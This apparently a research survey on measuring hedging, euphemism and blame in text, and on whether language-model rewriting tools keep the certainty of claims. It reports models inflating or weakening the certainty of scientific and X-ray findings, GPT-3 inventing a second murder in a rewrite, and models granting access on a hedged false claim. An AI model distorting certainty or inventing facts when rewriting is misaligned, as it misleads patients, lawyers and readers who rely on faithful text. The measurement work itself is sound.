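Some aspects affect the overall impression of certainty more than others. Findings with uncertainty about probability or suggestion got much lower overall ratings, while uncertainty about number or extent made little difference. An edit from "250 tenants" to "about 250 tenants" might therefore barely change an overall score, even though the difference would matter to a lawyer counting claimants. The same six aspects can also describe how claims are inflated. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in research papers, uses them and links greater overstatement to more certainty about probability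 ("will", "guaranteed"), extent ("fully") and number.

Pei and Jurgens then tested how far hedge words explain the ratings. The number of hedges in a finding correlated at 0.55 with its rated certainty, which accounts for about 30% of the variation. A model that predicted ratings from the frequency of each hedge word did far worse on new findings, with a correlation of −0.02, no better than guessing. Pei and Jurgens attribute this to the small share of findings that contain hedges. That explains the model's failure on a random sample better than its equal failure on the full test set, which included some findings chosen because they contained hedges.

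A simple model that used all words and short phrases scored 0.55 on the full test set and 0.44 on the random sample. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers and then trained further on the ratings, scored highest, with 0.63 and 0.57. So most of the usable information lay outside the hedge list, and even the best model's predictions matched human ratings only loosely.

They also applied SciBERT to 6,586 pairs, each made up of a finding in an abstract and its description in the news. The news versions were slightly less certain, by about 0.03 points on the six-point scale, although earlier studies had suggested that journalists drop scientists' hedges. In one pair, the abstract says that being bullied increases the risk of sleep disorders called parasomnias, and the news says that it "may" do so.

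In another pair, the abstract reports a raised risk of hip fracture only in short-term users of a stomach drug, with no association for long-term use. The matched news sentence says that long-term use may increase the risk. A certainty model would score this as a firm statement becoming a hedged one, although the news sentence makes a different claim. The same error can occur when scoring rewrites.

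### What a hedge count misses

Researchers still count hedges because counting takes little effort and anyone can check it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list of hedges, including "may", "perhaps" and "likely", and a second list of boosters, such as "clearly". The program matches whole words and ignores a match if a word such as "not" or "never" is among the three words before it. The lists sensibly include only words that usually express certainty or doubt in the texts under study, but the same words are used differently in other texts.

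"May" can give permission instead of expressing uncertainty. If "Tenants may use the heater overnight" is rewritten as "Tenants are allowed to use the heater overnight", the hedge count falls by one but the certainty stays the same. Technical terms can also be miscounted as hedges. One finding in Pei and Jurgens's data recommends a way to describe liquid-repellent surfaces, and the hedge list matched four words in it. Two were "apparent", from the technical term "apparent contact angle", and another was the "rather" in "rather than". Annotators rated the sentence's certainty at 4.0, well above the other examples printed with it.

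Writers can also express doubt without hedges. "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no word on the list, and it scored 1.5. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (Chen, Song and Heo, 2017) points to the phrase "conflicting results", which signals doubt more strongly than most hedges do. Verbs and sources can also change how certain a claim sounds. "The inspector proved that Harlow knew" is much more certain than "A neighbour claims that Harlow knew", though neither contains "may" or "perhaps".

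A hedge count also doesn't show which claim is hedged. Suppose the source text reads "Harlow knew the heater was faulty, and the tenants may sue", and the rewrite reads "Harlow may have known the heater was faulty, and the tenants will sue." Each version contains one hedge, so the count stays the same even though the accusation is weaker and the threat is stronger.

### Comparing the measures

Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, compared five measures on 949 sentences from life-science papers, which they had labelled as uncertain, neutral or certain. They correlated each measure's scores with those labels. Pei and Jurgens's SciBERT model came first. Close behind was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text in sequence, trained on sentences with three levels of certainty. Both did significantly better than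 the other three:

- BART, a general language model, which estimated whether each sentence implied "It is certain"
- GPT-4, which rated certainty from 1 to 100
- a count based on a list of 540 hedges

The result supports training measures on human ratings over counting words. It is weaker evidence against using language models as raters, because Shao and Sourati queried GPT-4 in September 2023 and much stronger models have appeared since. The test also suited the top-scoring measures, which had been trained on scientific or biomedical sentences. Only 50 of the 949 sentences were labelled "certain", so a measure could do well overall while being poor at recognising strong claims, which it would need to do to detect inflation.

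Shao and Sourati then had to score whole papers. Averaging the scores of the concluding sentences hid the few uncertain ones among many neutral ones, so they gave each paper the score of its least certain concluding sentence. A long complaint raises the same problem. If a tool hedges the one sentence that accuses Harlow and leaves the other nineteen unchanged, the average will hardly move. But the minimum wouldn't change either if the complaint already contained an even less certain sentence about something else.

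These rankings may not hold for complaints or reviews. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes hedge cues as precise markers of uncertainty whose detection still depends heavily on the subject area. Chen, Song and Heo cite an estimate that an accurate detector for a new field or type of text may need 3,000 to 5,000 hand-labelled sentences.

### Language models as detectors

Language models can be used to avoid that labelling. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prints a prompt for finding the hedges in a sentence, with example sentences whose hedges are already identified. Those hedges include "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind", which few people would think to put on a list. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also measures degree. Several language models estimate how confident each hedging expression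 sounds, and the resulting lexicon stores a spread of values for each expression instead of a single number. Such a lexicon would detect a change from "probably" to "might". The paper's prompt for rewriting answers with the lexicon describes the change as "only adjusting the tone", although a move from "might" to "certainly" would fail the evidence test.

A model asked for an overall rating may be responding to the topic rather than the wording. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to judge the strength of claims across academic fields. The model rated claims strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. The study notes that a model could be using the topic as an indirect cue. A source text and its rewrite share a topic, so this effect would not create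 a false difference between their scores, but it could hide a real one if the model gave both versions the score typical of that topic.

Some kinds of hedge are also harder for models than others. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) cites 2023 work by Yu and colleagues in which ChatGPT had particular difficulty with hedged causal claims. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), experimenters gave newer models the false statement that Alice was an administrator, hedged in various ways, and recorded how often the models gave her access she should not have had. The strongest models never did so when the statement included "might" or "probably", but nearly all the models handled hearsay poorly. Like the readers who believed what a company "said", they gave too little weight to the difference between a fact and a report of one.

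The same study supports the earlier suspicion that adding a hedge can change a text embedding less than a harmless rewording does. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, "Alice is an admin" scored 0.90 against an equally confident paraphrase and 0.92 against a version with "might".

### Disagreement and the smallest visible change

All of these detectors are trained on human annotations or tested against them, and annotators disagree. Saurí and Pustejovsky's annotators, who had strict tests to apply, reached a kappa of 0.82, which can be read like Krippendorff's alpha. In an earlier study by Victoria Rubin, annotators who sorted statements into five levels of certainty reached only 0.15, and stricter instructions raised this to 0.41. Pei and Jurgens's trained annotators reached an alpha of 0.67 for overall certainty and averaged 0.57 for the aspects.

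Better training would not remove all disagreement between annotators. Saurí and Pustejovsky examined a sample of their annotators' disagreements and judged that about two-thirds came from real ambiguity in the text. De Marneffe and colleagues gave their readers very loose instructions, and the readers reached a kappa of 0.53. On a quarter of the events, at least three readers chose one label and at least three chose another. When prosecutors wrote that a lawyer's fees "may be seized", six readers thought seizure probable and four thought it possible. De Marneffe and colleagues concluded that such a sentence has a distribution of readings rather than a single correct label. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) keeps some of that variety by training a separate classifier on each annotator's labels.

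This makes it hard to show a change in a single pair of texts. Suppose nine of ten readers call a claim certain in the source text, and five of ten other readers call it certain in the rewrite. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in seven. Some of this noise can be removed by having the same readers, or a model judge, compare the two versions directly.

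Studies with many pairs can detect much smaller shifts. Pei and Jurgens compared 6,586 pairs, and the 0.03-point difference between news and abstracts had a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about 0.01. A shift must be about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold, so even their study could reliably detect little below 0.03 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a study of 100 pairs with similarly scattered scores could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.23 points or more.

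More pairs do not help if the detector picks up decreases in certainty better than increases. Belem and colleagues rewrote scientific findings to make some versions less certain and others more certain, adding words such as "strongly" and "definitely" to raise the certainty. Pei and Jurgens's classifier for framing gave the less certain versions lower scores, but its scores did not change significantly for the more certain ones. Belem and colleagues suspect that a sentence the classifier already rates as highly certain has no room to score higher.

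They also tried a SciBERT model that sorts sentences into three classes, and scored each sentence by subtracting the probability of the least certain class from that of the most certain class. A sentence with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 for those classes scores 0.6. This score also has a ceiling, since it cannot exceed 1 however many boosters a tool adds. Plain, unhedged statements, which are common in scientific writing and angry complaints, start near the top of such scales. If a tool weakened a hundred of them and inflated another hundred by as much, the average score could still fall, which would make it look as if the tool weakens claims overall.

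## Annotated text and reader experiments: euphemism, severity and blame

A perfect certainty detector would miss both the euphemistic and the agentless Harlow rewrites because neither adds a hedge. Detecting these edits requires measuring how bad the wording makes things sound, who appears responsible, and whether an accusation has disappeared. Researchers developed most of the tools for other purposes, such as studying polite language or news reports of murder, so the tools need adapting before they can compare a source text with its rewrite.

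### Collecting and classifying euphemisms

In *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022) listed 184 phrases that English speakers use as euphemisms and searched American web pages for them. They called these phrases potentially euphemistic terms, because many also have a literal use. "Between jobs" is a euphemism for being unemployed, but it is literal in "choosing between jobs". The researchers labelled each example by hand and kept at most 30 of each kind per phrase. Their corpus has 1,382 euphemistic and 583 literal examples, covering 129 phrases about death, employment, politics, the body and other sensitive topics.

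Graduate students in language processing then labelled 500 of the examples. They agreed with each other and with the researchers about 72% of the time, and their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.415. They disagreed partly because some euphemisms become the ordinary word for a thing. Readers may also agree on what a phrase means but disagree on whether it is a euphemism, as they did with "slim" for "skinny".

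*A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task* (Lee, Feldman and Peng, 2022) describes a competition that used the corpus. The organisers put brackets around the phrase in each example, and 13 teams built programs to decide whether its use was euphemistic or literal. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F-scores for the two labels. A program that labelled every example "euphemistic" would be right on 70% of the test examples but score only about 0.41. The winning team scored 0.881, and RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, scored 0.839 with ordinary training on the examples.

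Those scores partly reflect memorization, since most phrases in the test also appeared in the training examples. Keh (2022), in *Exploring Euphemism Detection in Few-Shot and Zero-Shot Settings*, kept some phrases out of the training examples. RoBERTa's score fell from 0.836 to 0.740 on those phrases, but was 0.825 when each appeared three times in training. GPT-3, which had no training for the task, scored 0.507. An editing tool can produce phrases that were not in the training examples, so the lower scores better indicate how such a detector would do on rewrites.

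Recent work has extended the task to more languages. *When Does Language Transfer Help?* (2025) trains models on euphemisms in one language and then in another, and Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026), in *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, compare Turkish with English. Biyik and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a definition of euphemism, a sentence and the phrase to judge. Its average F-score was 0.75, against 0.77 for a far smaller model trained on the task. GPT-4o labelled phrases euphemistic more often than the annotators did, at 64% of examples against 52% on one English set and 77% against 59% on one Turkish set. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models may well do better, but they would still have the advantage of being told which phrase to judge.

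### Finding the phrase without the brackets

A program that has to find the euphemism itself does much worse. Lee, Gavidia and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for PETs*, built one on the idea that replacing a euphemism with a blunter phrase should make a sentence sound more negative. The program works in four steps:

1. It splits a sentence into words and common phrases.
2. It keeps those related to a sensitive topic.
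3. It replaces each one with 25 words or phrases that occur in similar contexts.
4. It ranks the candidates by how much the replacements change the scores for sentiment and offensiveness.

The program ranked the right phrase among its top two candidates in 725 of the corpus's 1,382 euphemistic sentences, about 52%. Picking two candidates at random would have succeeded about 26% of the time. In 184 sentences, the program lost the phrase before the ranking step. For example, it grouped the words of one sentence into "almost lost" and "my lunch", so "lost my lunch" was never a candidate. The test was also easier than checking a rewrite, because every test sentence contained a euphemism. Most sentences in a rewrite contain none, and the program would still name two candidates for each.

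Detecting that a tool has replaced a blunt phrase is even harder. A detector must find the mild phrase, match it to the words it replaced in the source text, and decide whether it is milder than they were. The grammar may also have changed, as when "killed two tenants" becomes "as a result two tenants lost their lives". A euphemism in the rewrite isn't evidence that the tool softened the text if the writer had already used it.

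The runners-up in the shared task improved their program by giving it plain descriptions of what each phrase stood for, which they had to collect by hand. A researcher who has both the source text and the rewrite already has the plain version in the source. It would therefore be better to ask a model judge which words replaced "faulty" and whether they are milder than to ask whether the rewrite contains a euphemism. Measuring how much milder they are requires a scale of severity rather than a yes-or-no label.

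### Putting severity on a scale

Sentiment classifiers give a rough measure of severity. When Gavidia and colleagues replaced the euphemisms in their corpus with blunt equivalents, the classifier's "negative" score rose by 54.6% on average and its "offensive" score by 30.0%. But each score is only the estimated probability that a text is negative or offensive, so a mild complaint and a savage one can receive the same "negative" score.

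This can work well, but it easily goes wrong. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a writer accused a city of telling "quite a few mistruths" to get an office approved, and Lee and colleagues' program tried other words in place of "mistruths".

| Replacement | Change in "negative" score |
|---|---|
| half-truths | −0.05 |
| half truths | +0.12 |
| untruths | +0.15 |
| falsehoods | +0.45 |
| outright lies | +0.54 |
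| blatant lies | +0.58 |

Most people would probably rank these accusations in much the same order. But deleting the hyphen from "half-truths" moved the score by 0.17, more than the difference between "mistruths" and "untruths", so the classifier's result for a single edit of that size means very little.

An intensity lexicon is a list that gives each word a number for its strength, so a researcher can look up the words an edit removed and the words it added. Felt and Riloff tried dictionaries of this kind, among others, in 2020. They wanted to sort phrases about firing, lying and stealing into euphemistic, neutral and derogatory ones. According to the shared task's organisers, the results were useful but fairly weak. A lexicon also ignores context, so it would score "killed the pilot light" as highly as "killed two tenants". (Toxicity scores measure something else, the hostility of the wording.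 A coroner's finding of unlawful killing is severe without being hostile.)

The scores in a lexicon have to come from people, who use rating scales differently. One rater might give everything a 9, while another never goes above 6. Best-worst scaling avoids this problem by showing raters four items at a time and asking them to pick the most severe and the least severe. Each answer settles five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as most severe, minus the share in which they chose it as least severe.

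Suppose a rater compares five endings for the sentence "Two tenants ...", four at a time. She sees all five possible sets of four, so each ending appears in four sets. If she always ranks the endings in the order below, her choices give these scores.

| Ending | Most severe | Least severe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed away | 0 | 4 | −1.00 |
| died | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| lost their lives | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
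| were killed | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| were murdered | 4 | 0 | +1.00 |

On this scale, an edit from "were murdered" to "were killed" changes the score three times as much as one from "were killed" to "lost their lives". That ratio is an accident of the method, because a perfectly consistent rater would produce the same five numbers for any five phrases, however close together they were. Distances are meaningful only when many raters judge many items and sometimes disagree. For example, if half of the raters put "lost their lives" below "died", both phrases would score about −0.13, correctly reflecting the lack of an agreed difference between them.

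The ranking also mixes two parts of accusatory force, severity and responsibility attribution. The tenants die in every version, but "were killed" adds that something or someone caused their deaths, and "were murdered" adds that a person intended them. To keep the two separate, a researcher could rank severity using words that don't indicate who acted, such as "faulty", "defective" and "lethal", and measure responsibility another way.

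### Grammar and blame

Psychologists have mostly studied how readers assign blame by changing the grammar of a report and asking who was responsible. Henley, Miller and Beazley (1995), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence*, had 54 college students read mock news reports of rape, battery, robbery and murder. When the reports of violence against women were in the passive voice, men thought the victim less harmed and the perpetrator less responsible. Women's ratings of harm and responsibility did not show this change, but both sexes became more accepting of such violence. The sample was small for a comparison between men and women.

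Niemi and Young (2016), in *When and Why We See Victims as Responsible*, gave participants descriptions of sexual assault in which the subject of most sentences was either the victim ("Lisa was forced by Dan") or the perpetrator ("Dan forced Lisa"). Participants then divided the blame between the two in percentages. They were more likely to shift some responsibility to the victim when she was the subject of most sentences, as Langen (2022) explains in *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court*. In related experiments, Niemi and Young found that people held victims more responsible the more strongly they endorsed "binding" values, such as loyalty and obedience to authority. The four studies had 994 participants in total, according to Live Science's *Blaming the Victim*.

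"Lisa was forced by Dan" and "Dan forced Lisa" pass all four tests, so if readers blame Dan less when they read the passive version, the edit has changed the text's effect on them but not its content. The agentless Harlow rewrite differs because it removes the firm. Bohner (2001) discusses how this shorter passive can hide who acted. A study that treats both kinds as "the passive" can't show whether readers responded to the grammar or to the missing information.

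Bohner also studied writers by having people watch a film of a rape scene without commentary and describe it in their own words. According to Langen's summary, those who mostly used the passive tended to hold the victim more responsible. The passive may therefore indicate what a writer thinks. If an editing tool introduced it, a reader could wrongly suspect the writer of sympathy for the perpetrator.

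Not every experiment finds that the passive protects the perpetrator. In *Shifting the Blame*, a study of how people read accounts of sexual assault, participants rated an attack involving physical force as more clearly an assault when the narrative was passive (6.70 on average) than when it was active (5.60). The difference was smaller but in the same direction for an assault involving alcohol. The framing did not significantly affect how much participants blamed the victim in either case.

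Other features of grammar may affect blame less than the order in which a text describes events. *The blame game* reports five experiments that compared "Mark was punching John" with "Mark punched John". The form of the verb had no effect on blame, but in the first three experiments readers blamed a person more if the text mentioned that person's action first. If an editing tool moves Harlow's sale of the heater from the first sentence of a complaint to the last, readers might therefore blame Harlow less, even if the wording of the accusation stays the same.

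This evidence is too mixed to treat every new passive as a loss of blame. A better reason to watch for passives is that an active sentence with "killed" must have a subject. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), a project in which participants annotate news about killings of women, lists active wording such as "he killed his wife" as good practice. This wording names the killer, however readers feel about him. Verbs that introduce someone's statement deserve the same attention. *Powerful yet Disempowered*, a review of research on how the media report sexual violence, describes a study in which 40% of stories cast doubt on the survivor with verbs such as "claimed".

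### Predicting blame from the wording

The experiments above used a handful of texts written for the purpose. Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues (2022), in *Dead or Murdered?*, instead collected ratings of 400 sentences from Italian news reports about the killing of women. Each of the 240 participants, most of them students, answered only one of three questions about responsibility: whether the sentence focuses on the murderer, whether it describes the death as caused by a human being, or whether it blames the murderer. The researchers expected "Blinded by jealousy, he killed her" to score high on focus and cause but lower on blame, because the jealousy partly excuses him.

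The ratings for focus, on a scale from 0 to 5, depended heavily on the construction.

| Construction | Focus on murderer | Focus on victim |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, active ("he killed her") | 3.90 | 2.66 |
| Killing, without a verb ("the murder") | 2.01 | 2.39 |
| Killing, passive ("she was killed") | 1.95 | 3.43 |
| Dying ("she died") | 1.87 | 3.92 |
| Event, impersonal ("it happened") | 1.17 | 2.20 |

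These are averages over different sentences about different crimes, so changing one sentence from active to passive might not lower its rating by two points. Readers also found almost the same focus on the murderer in "she was killed" and "she died", although only the first describes a killing. Focus ratings are therefore a poor substitute for checking what a rewrite still entails.

The researchers then trained programs to predict the ratings from the text and scored them by R², the share of the variation in ratings that a program explains. For blame on the murderer, a small Italian language model did best, with an R² of 0.61. A model that only counted words reached 0.49. "Kills", "murderer" and "ex" (for a former partner) raised the word-counting model's predictions, and "happened" lowered them. So much of the perceived blame depends on vocabulary, which is easy to count.

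The programs were poor at predicting the judgement that matters most for an agentless rewrite, which is how far a sentence presents the death as having no cause at all. No program explained much more than a tenth of the variation in participants' ratings of this. Minnema and colleagues advise against using the programs on other subjects, which would include complaints about heaters. The approach itself can be used on other subjects, and *Responsibility Framing under the Magnifying Lens of NLP* (2022), by Minnema, Ruggiero and colleagues, also applies it to Dutch and Flemish reports of traffic crashes.

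### Rewriting a text to raise the blame

A year later, Minnema, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, asked models to do the opposite of the agentless Harlow rewrite. Each model had to rewrite a sentence so that readers would hold the perpetrator more responsible, while keeping the facts the same. For example, "Woman murdered by husband" becomes "Man murders wife". They used mBART, a translation model that they trained further, and a 2022 version of GPT-3. Both models are now outdated, so their scores don't show what current tools can do.

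Raters scored each rewrite out of 10 for how responsible it made the perpetrator seem and how closely its content matched the source text. These are four of the seven systems.

| System | Blame | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with ten randomly chosen examples | 2.08 | 8.17 |
| mBART with the sentence alone | 2.14 | 7.72 |
| GPT-3 with a few carefully made examples | 3.57 | 7.97 |
| mBART with details of the case | 4.50 | 3.62 |

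The system that raised blame the most kept the least of the original content, and the one that kept the most content had the lowest blame score. The trade-off was not strict, since better examples gave GPT-3 a much higher blame score with almost no loss of similarity.

Minnema and colleagues called the exercise a pilot, and it used only four raters, all from the researchers' own circle. The raters scored only the rewrites for blame, so the evidence that blame rose comes from the earlier prediction program. On the program's scale, where 0 is an average sentence and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the source texts scored −0.51 and the rewrites by the better GPT-3 system scored 0.11.

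One source text was a quotation asking how people were supposed to feel after "two deaths". GPT-3 added that a man had killed his ex-wife and then his new partner, when in fact he had killed his former partner and then himself. mBART, which had the names and other details of the case, produced a correct sentence about the killing but left out the question.

Newer models may invent less, but the difficulty behind the error doesn't depend on the model's age. A tool can weaken an attribution of responsibility by deleting words, but to strengthen one it needs information about who acted. If the text doesn't include that information, the tool must get it elsewhere, make it up, or leave the sentence unchanged. A second pass through an editing tool therefore can't repair the agentless Harlow rewrite, because nothing in it identifies Harlow.

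### Counting the accusations that go missing

Ratings of severity and blame don't help when a rewrite drops an accusation completely. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, counted missing accusations outside editing, in 14 language models' answers to requests to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked every answer against a list of international crimes, such as genocide and war crimes, and recorded whether the answer presented the person as having committed each crime, opposed it, both or neither. It did the same for human rights and for the United Nations' development goals.

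Nobody has a list of everything such an answer should mention, so the researchers relied on agreement among the models. If at least 80% of the models with a valid answer accused a person of a crime, the researchers counted any answer that left out that accusation as an omission. In English, the models agreed on at least one crime for 310 figures from one group of developed countries. GPT-4o left out at least one of the agreed accusations for 9% of those figures.

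Under this standard, when all 14 models give a valid answer, leaving out an accusation counts as an omission only if at least 12 models mention it. The method therefore can't detect more than two models omitting the same accusation, and if most models avoid it, the method finds no omission. Answer length is another problem, since the models with the most omissions, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also tended to write shorter answers. Noels and colleagues did not correct for this.

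Checking a rewrite doesn't require agreement among models, because the source text shows which accusations the rewrite could have kept. A researcher would first list the accusations in the source text, each with its target. For the Harlow complaint, the list might say that Harlow sold a faulty heater, that it knew of the fault, that it killed two tenants, and that its conduct was disgraceful. A model judge would then look for each accusation in the rewrite and mark it as kept, weakened or missing. In the agentless rewrite, none of the four survives as an accusation against Harlow. Listing the accusations in the rewrite and looking for each one in the source text would catch any that the tool had added, such as the second murder that GPT-3 added.

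A tool that makes a text more concise will drop statements of every kind, so studies should count other statements as well as accusations. A tool that removes 20 of 100 accusations and 20 of 100 neutral statements is only shortening the text, but one that removes 20 accusations and only 5 neutral statements is removing accusations in particular. Noels and colleagues recorded praise as well as accusations, and anyone studying reviews should do the same, because a tool that deletes one criticism in five and none of the compliments makes a review kinder even if it leaves the remaining sentences unchanged.

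## Rewriting experiments: whether models keep the certainty of a claim

A rewrite can keep an accusation but make it sound more or less certain than the original. Belem and colleagues measured how often models change the certainty of a claim in everyday rewriting tasks. They gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them uncertain and half confident. Each model paraphrased all the sentences. It also rewrote the scientific findings for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

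### Counting changes in certainty

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites that express more or less certainty than their source texts. They divide it into inflation, where the rewrite sounds more certain, and weakening, where it sounds less certain. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain and 20 sound less certain, distortion is 50%, and inflation is 1.5 times as common as weakening. Any detectable change counts, so changing "shows" to "demonstrates" can count as much as changing "may" to "is".

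The blind model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, saw each pair in both orders and had to explain its reasoning before answering. If its two answers agreed on the direction of the change, the researchers kept the milder answer. If they conflicted, as they did for 7 to 18% of the scientific pairs, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged. That seems fair, because a stronger model that reviewed the conflicting pairs called half of them ties and could not settle another third.

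The judge matched the human consensus better than the average person did, but the human raters saw only scientific findings. The X-ray results therefore depend on a judge that nobody has checked against human raters on X-ray text.

An earlier version of the judge was tested on scientific pairs with known answers. It detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. On 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it reported nine increases and four decreases. The judge's errors alone could therefore produce a distortion rate of 13%, although some of those pairs may really have differed. The researchers who checked a sample by hand often disagreed about them.

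A change in certainty is harder to spot in a paraphrase, which changes most of a sentence, than in the known-answer pairs, which differed by only a few words. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always", and then had a model reword everything around it. When asked whether the meaning had survived, the judge model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages that contained only the planted change, but 60 of 77 that also had new wording around it. A checklist covering possibility, frequency and similar features cut this to 1 of 78. Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, still approved 19 of 80 with the checklist. Belem and colleagues asked their judge specifically about certainty, which should also help, but it may still have missed some changes.

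### Which way the claims moved

The table gives the distortion rate for each task, in percent, and the ratio of inflation to weakening for each kind of text.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Science: ratio | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified | X-ray: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 0.9 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 1.5 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.9 |
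| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 1.7 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 2.0 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 1.0 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen inflated scientific claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, Llama mostly weakened the claims and the other four models mostly inflated them.

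The models inflated scientific claims mainly when rewriting them as news. Averaged over the models, 39.7% of news rewrites were more certain than the source and 24.6% were less certain. Paraphrases, which are closer to polishing, weakened findings almost as often as they inflated them (23.9% and 26.7%). News style seems to encourage strong verbs. One paper reported studies that "provide evidence" about healing amputation wounds. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase, while Claude Haiku wrote that "Scientists have discovered" the effect.

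Belem and colleagues suggest that the X-ray sentences changed less because they describe individual patients, whom the models have no information about, while scientific findings resemble text the models were trained on. The prompts may also have contributed. The prompt for paraphrasing science included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, so a model had to replace a word like "suggest" even if it was already right. The X-ray prompt had no such rule. A polishing tool can also leave a hedge unchanged, so it might change certainty less often than these scientific paraphrases did.

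Most of the changes were slight. If only the pairs that the judge called clearly different are counted, distortion in news rewriting falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, though four of the five models still inflated claims more often than they weakened them.

Journalists also change the certainty of findings. The judge found a change in 23.9% of the published news sentences about the same findings, compared with 44.3% for the most faithful of the five models. The comparison probably favors the journalists, because the researchers kept only findings with a closely matching news sentence, which would exclude looser retellings. The journalists may also have had the rest of the paper, while the models had one sentence.

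### Larger models

The researchers repeated two of the tasks with larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are the percentages of rewrites that became more and less certain.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-ray paraphrase: more certain | X-ray paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
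| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger Claude models inflated findings in fewer news rewrites, but even Opus changed the certainty in more than half. In news rewriting, the full GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many findings as it inflated, but it inflated most of the X-ray sentences whose certainty it changed. Claude Sonnet did the opposite, inflating more often in news and weakening more often in X-ray paraphrases. The direction of change can therefore depend on both the model and the task. The experiments ran from March to May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

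Because the judge was itself a GPT model, the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with an older certainty classifier. It also rated more of GPT-5.4 mini's news rewrites as weakened than inflated (16.4% against 10.8%). But its results for Llama differed from the judge's, with far more inflation than weakening in the X-ray paraphrases (11.8% against 1.2%). The classifier was trained on scientific findings and may be inaccurate on X-ray reports, but the different results make it less certain that Llama is an exception.

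### Repeated rewriting

Changes may accumulate when a text goes through an editing tool several times. To test this, Belem and colleagues had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output until there were five versions, and compared each version with the original. Nearly all the change in scientific findings happened in the first version, but inflation kept growing in X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku had inflated 20% of these after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Weakening stayed below 15% for every model except Llama.

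One chain of paraphrases began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning fluid around the lungs. A later version said they "may be present", and a still later one said they "are present". Sentences that had become more certain than the source rarely went back, but those that had become less certain often became more certain later. This may be because the X-ray sentences had about three times as many words expressing doubt as the scientific ones (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54), which left more for later paraphrases to remove.

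### Explanations

A heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain, so a set of mostly hedged sentences would show inflation even if the model had no preference for certainty. Likewise, a set of mostly flat assertions would show weakening, because they can hardly become more certain. Belem and colleagues ranked the source texts by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. If the limits of the scale were the only cause, inflation in the bottom quarter should roughly match weakening in the top quarter. Instead, every model but GPT-5.4 nano inflated 50 to 75% of the least certain scientific findings and weakened 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. Llama was again an exception, weakening confident text at least as often as it inflated uncertain text. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite inflated about 20% of even the most certain findings.

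Length explains only part of the effect. Hedges take up words, and shorter rewrites tended to sound more certain. But the difference between news rewriting and paraphrasing remained after the researchers controlled for length. Even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models inflated the certainty of about half.

Models normally pick each word with some randomness, but this does not cause the distortion either. When the researchers made the models always take the most probable word, distortion rose by 9 to 20%, and most of the extra changes were inflation.

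These results don't show what causes the changes. Models may have learned from science journalism, which often drops hedges, or training on human preferences may favour answers that sound decisive. The researchers tested neither idea, but they checked whether models strengthen claims they judge likely and weaken those they judge unlikely. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to explain much.

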